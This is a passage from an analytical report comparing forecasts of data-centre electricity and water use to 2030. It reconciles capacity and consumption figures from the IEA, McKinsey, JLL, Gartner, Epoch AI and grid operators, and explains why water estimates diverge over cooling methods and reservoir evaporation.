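None of the scenarios replaces GPUs with another kind of machine. The High ASIC scenario adds custom chips such as Google's TPUs and leaves the number of GPUs unchanged. IDC forecasts shipments of high-end GPUs in units equivalent to NVIDIA's B300, on the reasoning that factories can produce only a limited amount of silicon and that a chip's power rises with its silicon area. Smith and colleagues therefore keep the rated power of new GPU servers almost constant after 2026. They also say they do not model technological breakthroughs. Their forecast of 649 TWh thus assumes that the country will keep installing servers much like those of 2026.

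The shipment forecasts are unstable. In recent datasets, IDC cut its forecast of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because buyers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Orders are a reasonable guide to shipments over the next six months to two years, but later shipments are much less certain. Smith and colleagues assign all the world's custom AI chips to the United States because they lack data on how many are elsewhere. This probably makes their central estimate somewhat too high.

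EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* counts data centres instead of servers, using state-level data on sites in operation, under construction and announced. It projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030, close to Smith and colleagues' full range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The two forecasts use different evidence, so their agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are so wide that some overlap was very likely.

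### The IEA's projections for the world

The IEA's 2025 report put world consumption at about 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses in total, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. (The newspaper gave this as 3% of the world's energy, but it is 3% of the world's electricity.)

This figure comes from the IEA's Base Case, one of four scenarios. In the Lift-Off Case, companies adopt AI faster and suppliers overcome shortages of chips and grid equipment, so consumption triples by 2030. Starting from 415 TWh in 2024, that would be about 1,250 TWh. The Headwinds Case has slower adoption and less investment.

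The High Efficiency Case is the most relevant to hardware. It keeps demand for AI and digital services the same as in the Base Case but adds smaller, more efficient models and a possible shift of computing to edge devices, which are closer to the user. In its 2026 update, the IEA expects this case to diverge from the Base Case later than it first expected, because companies are investing heavily and AI agents, which need far more computing per task, are spreading.

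The April 2026 update barely changed the central projection. The IEA now expects consumption to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, shows electricity use roughly tripling at AI-focused data centres over the same period and growing by about 40% at conventional ones. Together with the IEA's figure of around 465 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2030, this implies that they used about 140 TWh in 2025 and that conventional sites go from about 345 to 485 TWh.

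The IEA's model also starts from server shipments, using Omdia's projections that annual shipments of AI chips will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. By 2030, companies would be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling. Even five years at the 2030 rate would add only 100 GW, which is why the IEA's result is far below RAND's 327 GW.

The IEA defends the slower growth by pointing to shortages. Analysts estimate that the world can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Grid connections can take five to ten years in many places, and new gas turbines take about five. The IEA accepts that booming investment would seem to justify a higher Base Case. However, it thinks these limits will hold growth back until about 2030, and it sees more room for growth to exceed its forecast after that.

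Because the calculation starts from shipments, it does not use the number of requests people send to AI systems. Kauf notes that models and hardware are becoming more efficient very quickly, so the projected consumption implies rapid growth in new uses such as agents. If those uses did not appear, companies would presumably buy fewer servers or leave them idle more often, and the projection would be too high.

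The IEA's November 2026 World Energy Outlook includes *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), which is based on policies that governments have already set out. In this scenario, data centres use about 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, and AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The April figures imply a share of about 70%. Some of the rise in the forecast from 950 to 1,000 TWh may be rounding.

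For the United States, the Berkeley researchers forecast much higher electricity use than the IEA. Smith and colleagues read the IEA's 2025 projection as about 430 TWh for 2030, and their own central estimate is 50% higher, a difference of more than 200 TWh. They describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments.

### McKinsey, JLL and Gartner

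The consulting firm McKinsey divides its forecast by type of work. An earlier version projected world demand of 171 to 219 GW in 2030, with a high case of 298 GW. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* gives a single projection, rising from 82.3 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030.

| Work | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inference | 20.9 GW | 93.3 GW | 35% |
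| AI training | 23.1 GW | 62.2 GW | 22% |
| Other computing | 38.3 GW | 63.5 GW | 11% |
| Total | 82.3 GW | 219.0 GW | 22% |

McKinsey names only its own "Data Center Demand Model" as the source. It does not explain how the model turns requests into gigawatts, which chips it assumes, or whether the gigawatt figures cover only the computing load or the whole site.

McKinsey says that more efficient hardware, smaller models and simpler number formats could slow growth to between 4% and 7% a year, particularly since permits and grid limits also restrict new construction. If this range refers to inference, as the passage suggests, inference would need only 25 to 29 GW in 2030 instead of 93 GW, and the world total would be about 151 to 155 GW. The forecast therefore depends heavily on assumptions about efficiency, but McKinsey publishes none of the calculations needed to judge how likely the slower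 growth is.

JLL, a property services company, expects less construction. Its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* forecasts that companies will add 97 GW between 2025 and 2030, for a total of 200 GW. This includes the sites of the largest cloud companies, rented space and companies' own server rooms. JLL gives growth rates by region and costs per megawatt but does not explain how it calculated the total. It says inference growth depends on applications that "don't yet exist at scale".

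Gartner (2026) gives the highest of the three forecasts, with 290 GW of capacity and more than 1,200 TWh of consumption in 2030. It expects consumption to reach 565 TWh in 2026, with 31% going to AI-optimised servers, and those servers to overtake conventional ones in 2027. Only clients can see the full forecast, but Gartner publishes figures for both capacity and consumption, unlike McKinsey and JLL.

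### Reconciling gigawatts with terawatt-hours

At full load all year, 290 GW would use 2,540 TWh. Gartner's 1,200 TWh is 47% of that, and the same calculation with its 2026 figures gives 49%.

The table converts the other capacity forecasts at a load factor of 50%.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year | Consumption in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | 103 GW | 200 GW | 14% | 876 TWh (converted) |
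| IEA, April 2026 | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% | 950 TWh |
| McKinsey | 82 GW | 219 GW | 22% | 959 TWh (converted) |
| Gartner | 447 TWh | over 1,200 TWh | 22% | over 1,200 TWh |

McKinsey's 219 GW and the IEA's 950 TWh are thus almost the same forecast for 2030. Much of the apparent disagreement among published figures comes from comparing one forecast's capacity with another's consumption, or from converting between the two as if data centres always ran at full load.

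The match between McKinsey and the IEA may be partly luck, however. McKinsey's 82.3 GW for 2025 would have to run at a load factor of 67% to use the IEA's 485 TWh. If both are right, the load factor falls to 50% by 2030, but neither predicts such a fall. A different definition of capacity would not explain it. If McKinsey counts only computing load, and American average PUEs apply worldwide, the load factor still falls from about 46% to 36%. McKinsey probably starts from a smaller base than the IEA and expects faster growth. JLL matches the IEA better, since its capacity and the IEA's consumption give a load factor of 54% in both 2025 and 2030.

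Gartner and the IEA also disagree about growth. Gartner's estimate for 2025 is 38 TWh below the IEA's, but its forecast for 2030 is at least 250 TWh above. Gartner expects the grid to supply less power than new data centres will need, and it is unclear how far its 290 GW figure allows for that shortfall.

The higher American estimate would close most of this gap. Replacing the IEA's 430 TWh for the United States with the 649 TWh from Smith and colleagues raises the IEA's 2025 projection for the world from 945 to about 1,160 TWh, which is close to Gartner's figure. This total is probably too high, because some of the custom chips that Smith and colleagues place in the United States are already counted in the IEA's total for other countries. Still, the calculation makes a world figure between 950 and 1,200 TWh look reasonable, provided AI companies can get the chips and grid connections.

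The load factor adds almost as much uncertainty. At 219 GW of capacity, raising or lowering the load factor by ten percentage points changes annual consumption by 192 TWh.

### How much of the 2030 total is inference

Forecasts with similar totals can still differ on how much of the electricity AI will use. At a load factor of 50%, the 155.5 GW of AI capacity in McKinsey's forecast would use about 680 TWh a year, whereas the IEA forecasts 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres. Part of the difference may be that the IEA's figure excludes AI work in conventional data centres. JLL expects AI to make up about half of all workloads in 2030, while McKinsey expects it to make up 71% of capacity.

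Within AI, the forecasters expect inference to take a larger share than training by 2030, but they disagree about the starting split. McKinsey puts training slightly ahead in 2025, and at its growth rates inference catches up in 2026. JLL expects inference to overtake training in 2027. Smith and colleagues attribute most AI server power in 2024 to inference. They assign every AI server without a GPU or other AI chip to inference, which explains some of the difference.

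The Berkeley researchers have also revised their forecast of training's share. In the 2024 edition, they projected that training would grow to between 50% and 53% of AI server electricity by 2028. In the 2026 edition, on advice from Omdia and others in the industry, they projected that it would fall to about 20% of AI server *power* by 2030.

Training takes a larger share of electricity than of installed server power, because training servers are busy more of the time. If 20% of installed server power goes to training at 80% utilisation, and the rest to inference at 20%, the average draw is 36% of rated power. Training accounts for 12 of those 36 points, or a third. Inference uses the other two thirds or so of AI server electricity, which is close to the 60% of AI capacity in McKinsey's forecast. The same calculation for the High Inference Energy scenario gives an average draw of 46%, which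 matches the 28% rise in average server power that Smith and colleagues report.

Inference is a smaller share of everything data centres do than of AI work alone. It accounts for 43% of McKinsey's total capacity in 2030, although the figure in McKinsey's text is "roughly 30 to 40 percent". For the United States, Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of all data-centre electricity. Inference's two-thirds share of that is about 37% of the total, before cooling. In both forecasts, more than half of the 2030 total goes to training, other computing and the equipment around them. More efficient inference machines would leave that portion largely unchanged.

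## What construction and metered use show so far

The IEA estimates that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Use at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in all electricity demand at 3%. Spencer and Singh (2026) note in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's April update, that the data centre total matches the agency's earlier projection. This is weaker support for the projection than it seems, because the 2025 figure also comes from the IEA's model of server shipments.

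The largest companies' own reports are the closest thing to metered figures. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the world total and 20% more than the year before. That figure is partly an estimate, because the IEA worked out Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures. None of the four had published data for 2025 when the update came out.

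If AI-focused sites used about 140 TWh in 2025, as the IEA's projections imply, they accounted for roughly two-thirds of that year's 70 TWh increase. They would need to grow by about 27% a year to reach the IEA's figure for 2030, which is around half the 2025 rate of 50%. Five more years at the 2025 rate would take them past 1,000 TWh. The IEA is therefore forecasting a marked slowdown, and growth in 2025 can't show whether it will happen.

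*ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) gives meter readings from ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, for data centres outside the areas of most city-owned and cooperative utilities. As of February 2025, these sites had approval to draw 2,805 MW, but the most ERCOT had seen them draw was 1,397 MW, about half. Their average draw must have been lower, so Smith and colleagues' load factor of 50% would have been too high for them at that stage, although some were probably still installing servers.

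### Tracking sites by satellite

Epoch AI estimates the power of individual AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a rough measure of the computing inside:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power capacity of the computing equipment, and the cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then multiplies IT power by a peak PUE, usually 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, to get the capacity of the whole site. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method fails when the analyst misidentifies the equipment, as when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for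 cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an implausible 1.5 GW. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI's tracker covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, and 99 sites with 46% by early December. Epoch AI estimates that these 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power capacity, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads, and expects them to draw 60–80% of capacity on average.

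Dividing the 20.4 GW at tracked sites by Epoch AI's estimated coverage of 46% gives 44 GW for all AI data centres, about 50% more than the 29.6 GW Epoch AI counted a year earlier. RAND's path, as reconstructed above, reaches 38 GW at the end of 2026. But the 90% interval for coverage runs from 30% to 79%, so the total could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW. That range is too wide to distinguish growth of 40% a year from growth of 70%. The 44 GW also depends on the chip counts, because Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the computing capacity at its sites with the total in its chip sales database. The tracking does provide evidence that at least about 20 GW exists at identifiable sites.

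The largest sites are growing faster than the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing has doubled every seven months, as Epoch AI found in June. These rates imply that computing per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year, the improvement EPRI assumed. This result mostly confirms that companies are installing the newer chips, since Epoch AI often calculates a site's computing from its power and the specifications of the chips it probably contains.

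In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana first, at 1,037 MW of IT power. Later that month, Colossus 2 in Memphis took the lead with 1,246 MW. The largest planned site on the list, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If nobody builds a bigger site first, the next doubling of the record will take more than 18 months.

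### Plans and progress at Stargate

Stargate is a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI, with Oracle and the investment company SoftBank as its main partners. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Stargate's operating capacity in the United States at 0.3 GW, all of it at Abilene, Texas, with more than 9 GW planned by 2029. Epoch AI had first published an estimate of 0.6 GW, but halved it within a week after a post by Oracle implied that only 0.2 GW of computing equipment was running.

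By November, Abilene had about 824 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 1.15 GW for the whole site, close to the 1.2 GW that Epoch AI had expected by the end of the year. Capacity had nearly quadrupled in seven months, so the low April figure was little help in predicting how fast construction would go.

Other Stargate sites have moved more slowly than planned. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. Seven months later, Epoch AI could see no large-scale data-centre construction at Lordstown and expected the Milam County site to be finished only in late 2028. OpenAI also dropped a 900 MW expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft then agreed to use an adjacent site of the same size, so the cancellation did not necessarily reduce total construction.

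Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counts more than 23 GW of data-centre IT capacity under construction worldwide, for AI and other work. If a site takes 18 months to two years to build, companies are completing about 12 to 15 GW a year, or roughly 15 to 20 GW with cooling. This rate is nearly enough to reach JLL's 2030 total, which needs an average of 19 GW a year, but construction would have to speed up to reach McKinsey's, which needs 27 GW a year.

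### Why connection requests overstate demand

By December 2024, companies had asked to connect 63 GW of large loads to the Texas grid, and by January 2026 they had asked for more than 230 GW. In May 2026, ERCOT (2026) put the queue at about 438 GW, roughly 89% of it for data centres. The state's peak demand has never exceeded 85 GW, and the data centres in the queue would alone need almost four times the capacity that Gartner gives for the whole world in 2025.

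Many requests for grid connections are duplicates. Developers can build a data centre in two or three years, but power lines and power stations often take longer, so developers ask several utilities for a connection and choose the one that can supply them soonest. An initial request costs little, and developers usually sign a binding contract only after the utility has told them the price and the date. Grid operators often cannot tell when two utilities have received the same proposal, and utilities have little reason to object because regulators let them earn a return on new equipment. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres being built. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) gives the full argument behind the LEI chip comparison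 mentioned earlier.

Even a real project may draw much less power than its developer requested. The IEA points out that developers often request a larger connection than they need at first, then fill the building with servers gradually. The Texas meter readings are consistent with this.

Grid operators have begun to discount the requests. S&P Global reports that ERCOT lowered its 2025 forecast to reflect how past projects had turned out and moved start dates back by 180 days. According to Utility Dive, Texas utilities reported a total load of 208 GW for 2030, which ERCOT cut to 138 GW. The consultancy Ascend expects 120 GW, assuming that about 55% of the proposed load gets built, with delays. In June 2026, ERCOT's board approved a process called Batch Zero, which sorts requests by how advanced each project is and gives full allocations only to mature, fully studied projects.

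### Comparing load forecasts with chip supply

London Economics published its study in July 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. The study warns that households could end up paying for power stations and gas pipelines that data centres never use. It tests the American load forecasts in four steps:

1. Add up the data-centre forecasts of grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the American electricity sector, using the lowest case where there are several. These forecasts imply 57 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030.
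2. Estimate the site power needed per AI chip, including other equipment and cooling. This rises from about 1,500 watts in 2025 to 1,750 in 2030.
3. Divide the growth by the power per chip, which gives an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. Compare this with world production, starting from 3.85 million chips in 2023 and growing by an average of 10.7% a year.

World chip production would then support only 63 GW of new data centres over the six years, so the United States would need about 90% of the chips, although it accounts for less than half of world demand.

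The result depends heavily on step 4. The consultancy took its growth rates mostly from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, but AI chips have grown much faster. Its total of 63 GW averages 10.5 GW a year, while the IEA cites an estimate that memory supplies could support 25 GW a year. At that higher rate, the American forecasts would need less than 40% of supply, which is quite possible. The chip comparison is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt the forecasts, though the evidence of duplicate requests still is.

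### Shortages of power equipment

Developers wait five years or more for many grid connections, about five years for gas turbines, and two to three years for large transformers. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. The head of the American power company NextEra said that year that the cost of a new gas plant had risen from $785 per kilowatt in 2022 to $2,400.

Some developers plan to avoid the queue by generating their own power, as at least three of the seven Stargate sites will. Kauf reports 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres, but Spencer and Singh found from satellite images that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. A site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load, and it has to buy turbines from the same manufacturers as everyone else. Spencer and Singh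 expect on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030.

### The memory shortage

By early 2026, memory was limiting production of AI chips more than packaging was. Leading GPU systems had less than 150 GB of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 GB by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new memory factory takes around two years to start production, so Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. War in the Middle East is another risk because it has cut supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling and have no good substitute for.

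The 25 GW ceiling includes servers but not their cooling, so it corresponds to roughly 30 to 35 GW of data-centre capacity a year. In the reconstruction of RAND's path, AI companies add 29 GW in 2027, which is within the limit. They add 49 GW in 2028, which would need a large increase in memory output within a year.

The LPDDR in most unified-memory machines is probably scarce as well, because manufacturers make it from the same kind of silicon wafers as HBM, and AI servers with Grace processors also use it. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of conventional memory. If the same ratio holds for LPDDR, the 256 GB in EXO Labs' M3 Ultra takes about as much wafer capacity as 85 GB of HBM, slightly less than the 96 GB on a Grace Hopper. Replacing GPUs with such machines would therefore relieve the memory shortage only if each machine did nearly as much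 work as the GPU it replaced.

### Money, and how far ahead the records reach

Arnold puts the 2026 capital spending of the 14 largest listed data-centre operators at close to $750 billion. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of total capacity, so $750 billion would pay for about 25 GW even if all of it went into AI sites. On RAND's reconstructed path, AI companies add 142 GW in 2030. That would cost about $4.3 trillion unless the cost per watt, which has hardly changed so far, falls sharply.

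Site tracking cannot directly determine the 2030 total. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has begun, which in practice limits its coverage to the next two or three years. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so many of the buildings that will be running at the end of 2030 don't yet exist.

Orders for power equipment show what is coming further ahead because the equipment takes longer to arrive. At current lead times, a gas turbine ordered in December 2026 would arrive around the end of 2031, so any new gas plants that supply data centres in 2030 will mostly use turbines that buyers have already ordered. A developer who joins a five-year connection queue now will also lack power in 2030, unless the site can generate its own or take over a connection that someone else has given up.

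## How water forecasts are made and why they differ

Forecasters estimate data-centre water use by multiplying an electricity forecast by one or more water factors, which give the water used per unit of electricity. Two forecasts from 2026 differ more than 14-fold for 2030, and they count different water. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's water institute, puts the water used to generate data centres' electricity at 9.3 trillion litres. *Tech Thirst* (Le and Selvaraju, 2026), an article from the research firm Rystad Energy, puts the cooling water used at data centres at 644 billion litres.

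A full estimate adds the two kinds together with the formula introduced earlier:

water = computing energy × (WUE + PUE × water per kilowatt-hour generated)

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviews 31 studies and gives the same formula, summed over regions, types of data centre and periods. The WUE and PUE values have to describe the same kind of site, because the cooling system largely determines both. An analyst who combines a low WUE from one study with a low PUE from another may be modelling a data centre that could not be built.

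### What different cooling systems use

In a conventional data centre, air carries heat from the servers to a loop of chilled water. A chiller, which is a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop that runs to a cooling tower outside. The tower sprays the warm water through moving air, and the water that evaporates carries the heat away. Operators also drain some of the remaining water regularly, because evaporation leaves minerals behind. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator, without evaporating any water.

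The phrase "closed-loop cooling" can mislead, because a sealed loop that cools the servers may still pass its heat to an open cooling tower, which evaporates water. If the outdoor equipment is also sealed and dry, the site needs little water beyond the first filling. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data centre with 100 MW of computing equipment takes roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million litres. A cooling tower for a site of that size can evaporate as much within a day.

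Dry cooling usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, but a dry cooler cannot, so the chillers in a dry-cooled system use more electricity in hot weather. Le and Selvaraju estimate that dry cooling saves about 2.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy but needs another 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

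Liquid-cooled racks can avoid much of this trade-off. Liquid flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and removes heat far more effectively than air, so it can enter the rack warm. If the rack accepts liquid at 45°C, a dry cooler can supply it without a chiller whenever the outside air is below about 40°C, which saves both water and electricity. A rack that needs colder liquid still depends on a chiller, and its operator has to choose between evaporating water and using more power. WUE and PUE therefore depend partly on the servers, and a forecaster who replaces racks cooled by warm liquid with air-cooled machines has to change both values as well as the computing energy.

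### The 100 MW site on two grids

The 100 MW site described earlier, at half load and a PUE of 1.14, draws 438 million kWh a year from the grid, of which 384 million reach its computing equipment. The table shows how much water the same computing would need with different cooling systems.

The evaporative version has a PUE of 1.14 and a WUE of 2.15, on the assumption that dry cooling would save all of the tower's water. This WUE is slightly higher than the 1.8 or so that The Water Network gives as typical for evaporative cooling. The two dry versions add 0.30 and 0.74 to the PUE. For warm-liquid cooling, the table uses a WUE of 0.22 and a PUE of 1.04, the lowest national averages for 2030 in the studies that Masanet reviewed.

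American electricity generated without hydropower consumes 1.11 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, according to a recent estimate. Hydropower consumes 4.32 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to one of several published averages for American dams.

| Cooling | On site (million litres a year) | Total, grid without hydropower | Total, hydropower grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 830 | 1,310 | 2,720 |
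| Dry with chillers, less extra electricity | 0 | 610 | 2,390 |
| Dry with chillers, more extra electricity | 0 | 800 | 3,120 |
| Warm liquid, mostly dry | 80 | 530 | 1,810 |

On the first grid, dry cooling with chillers cuts total water use by 39% to 53%. On the second, the change ranges from a 12% saving to a 15% increase, because the power stations may consume more extra water than the site saves. Dry cooling breaks even when the water consumed per kilowatt-hour generated equals the water saved on site divided by the extra electricity used. This threshold is 2.9 litres per kilowatt-hour if dry cooling needs 0.74 extra kilowatt-hours, and 7.2 litres if it needs 0.30. Warm-liquid cooling cuts total water use on both grids because it needs less water on site and less electricity.

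For the town where the site stands, the source of the water matters as well as the total amount used. A dry-cooled site takes almost nothing from the town's supply, even if a reservoir hundreds of kilometres away loses more water.

### Three forecasts for the world

Aczel and colleagues multiply data-centre electricity by the world-average amount of water used to generate each kilowatt-hour. They use 448 TWh for 2025 and the IEA's 945 TWh for 2030. This gives 4.5 and 9.3 trillion litres, or about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour in both years. They attribute 3.7 trillion litres of the 2030 total to AI, assuming it uses 40% of the electricity. They discuss cooling water at data centres but do not include it in these totals. Reuters' *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* (2026) reported that data centres "consumed" the 4.5 trillion litres, which readers could easily mistake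 for water piped into the buildings.

Le and Selvaraju count only direct cooling water. They estimate 222 billion litres in 2025, rising to 644 billion in 2030 if companies take no further water-saving measures. The 2030 figure falls to 543 billion with moderate measures and to 388 billion with aggressive ones, which is still 75% above the 2025 estimate.

The IEA's figures lie between the two. According to Arup, an engineering firm, annual consumption in the IEA's base case rises from 560 billion litres to 1,200 billion by 2030.

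| Forecast | Water counted | Starting figure (billion litres) | 2030 (billion litres) | Litres per kWh, start | Litres per kWh, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aczel and colleagues | Electricity generation | 4,500 | 9,320 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| IEA | On site, generation and some manufacturing | 560 | 1,200 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Le and Selvaraju | On-site cooling | 222 | 644 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The last two columns show each total divided by data-centre electricity use: 415 TWh for the IEA's starting figure, 448 TWh for the other two, and 945 TWh for 2030.

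The apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour in the Rystad figures may come from this division. Rystad sells its electricity forecast to clients. If cooling used the same amount of water per kilowatt-hour in both years, Rystad's water totals would imply about 1,300 TWh of electricity use in 2030, close to the more than 1,200 TWh that Gartner published in 2026. Rystad may therefore expect more electricity use, more evaporation per kilowatt-hour, or both.

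The starting level of 0.5 litres is plausible. Le and Selvaraju list recent company averages of 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing energy at Amazon, 0.19 at Meta and 0.27 at Microsoft. Digital Realty and Equinix, which rent out data-centre space, report 0.59 and 0.91. Amazon's sites range from 0.02 in Stockholm to 2.85 in Jakarta, so a company average is a poor guide to any one building. Amazon and Meta calculate WUE from water withdrawn, which makes their figures higher than they would be if they used water consumed.

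The UN University and Rystad forecasts differ because they count different kinds of water. Added together, they give roughly 10 trillion litres for 2030, of which on-site cooling makes up about 6%. The IEA's total includes water for both on-site cooling and electricity generation, and Masanet lists it among the few studies with figures for the water used to make equipment. Yet it is only about an eighth of the UN University's figure, even though both are based on 945 TWh of electricity use. Differences in the kinds of water counted cannot explain this gap, so the remaining explanation is the amount of water each forecast assigns to a kilowatt-hour of generation.

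### Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs

Water evaporates from the surface of every reservoir, and analysts disagree about how much of the loss to attribute to hydropower. They have to make two choices:

- They can count all the evaporation (the gross method) or subtract what the land and river would have lost before anyone built the dam (the net method).
- They can assign the whole loss to electricity or divide it among the reservoir's uses, which often include irrigation, flood control and recreation.

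For American hydropower, the gross method gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour when all the water loss is assigned to electricity. The net method, with the loss shared equally among uses, gives 4.32, the value used for the hydropower grid above. Masanet finds that published consumption figures for other kinds of power station mostly fall between zero and 5 litres. Hydropower's withdrawal factor can be more than a thousand times its consumption factor, because some analysts count all the water that flows through a dam's turbines, even though it continues downstream.

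Hydropower supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity. At 84 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would add 12 litres to the world average, and at 4.32 it would add 0.6. American reservoirs may not be typical, but the two methods' contributions to the average differ by more than the UN University's entire factor of 10 litres.

The report's figures for individual countries suggest that it uses high values for reservoirs. Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of Brazilian electricity at almost three times the world average, or about 29 litres per kilowatt-hour. Ordinary thermal power stations could not produce a figure that high. Brazil depends heavily on hydropower, but it also burns plant material, which Aczel and colleagues give a water footprint more than 30 times that of coal. Masanet gives the report the lowest mark for explaining how it counts reservoir evaporation. Of the studies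 that estimate indirect water use, 85% neither mention hydropower's role nor explain their method. The IEA's 2025 report received the same mark, but its total of 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour for all kinds of water is too low to include much reservoir evaporation.

The choice also affects advice about cooling. Across the whole range of extra electricity that Rystad gives, dry cooling with chillers would increase total water use at the UN University's average of 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, but reduce it at about 1 litre per kilowatt-hour.

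Data centres should get a share of reservoir losses if the aim is to divide all the water that a country's electricity consumes among its customers. But forecasts to 2030 are mostly about growth, and an existing reservoir loses almost the same amount of water whether or not a new data centre opens nearby. River flow limits how much electricity the dam can produce in a year, so most of the additional electricity must come from other sources. The lower factors are therefore a better guide to how much more water the world will consume because of data centres, unless their demand leads to new dams.

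Even by its own method, the UN University's total is probably too high, because it applies the world-average water footprint to all data-centre electricity, although about 45% is used in the United States. The report lists American electricity among several grids with water footprints 43% to 66% below that average, or 3.4 to 5.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the American share used 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour and the rest used the world average, the 2030 total would be about 7 trillion litres instead of 9.3 trillion. Aczel and colleagues also use nearly the same water footprint per kilowatt-hour for 2030 as for 2025, although growth in wind and solar power should reduce it.

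### Estimates for the United States

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023 and about 800 billion indirectly. Dividing by the 176 TWh of electricity the data centres used gives 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour on site and 4.5 at power stations and reservoirs. The second value falls within the UN University's range for the country, so the two reports roughly agree on how much water is consumed in generating American electricity.

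Bluefield Research, a water consultancy, expects data centres' indirect water consumption to rise from 54 billion gallons (204 billion litres) in 2025 to 91 billion gallons (344 billion litres) in 2030, according to Megaproject's *Data centre electricity demand set to nearly double to 8.9% by 2030*. The 2025 figure is about a quarter of what Shehabi and colleagues found for 2023, although data centres used more electricity in 2025. A different treatment of reservoirs would be enough to explain the difference. Bluefield expects 72% of total consumption in 2030 to occur off site, which implies about 134 billion litres on site.

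In a 2025 study in *Nature Sustainability*, Xiao and colleagues estimated that American AI servers would have a water footprint of 731 to 1,125 billion litres a year between 2024 and 2030, depending on how many servers companies install. The estimate can exceed Rystad's cooling forecast for all the world's data centres because it includes indirect as well as direct water use. The footprint also depends on the efficiency of servers and cooling, the location of new sites, and how quickly the grid changes. The best practices they examined could cut the footprint by up to 86%. The low WUE and PUE in the warm-liquid example above come from this study, which considers a large shift to advanced liquid cooling by 2030.

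*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only the water that data centres take for cooling. It uses reports from five of the largest cloud companies and seven companies that rent out data centre space. If water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level, it forecasts that American data centres will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons (300 to 570 billion litres) in 2030 and consume about three-quarters of it. Improving water efficiency by 10% a year would roughly halve both amounts.

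Masanet made two estimates for 2030, one from the lowest inputs in the reviewed literature and one from the highest, to show how much such choices can change a result.

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | 295 TWh | 612 TWh |
| WUE | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Litres per kWh generated | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| Total water | about 400 billion litres | about 9,700 billion litres |

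The totals differ 24-fold. Differences in computing energy account for a factor of two, and those in water and cooling assumptions account for the remaining factor of nearly 12. The high estimate for this country is larger than the UN University's estimate for the whole world.

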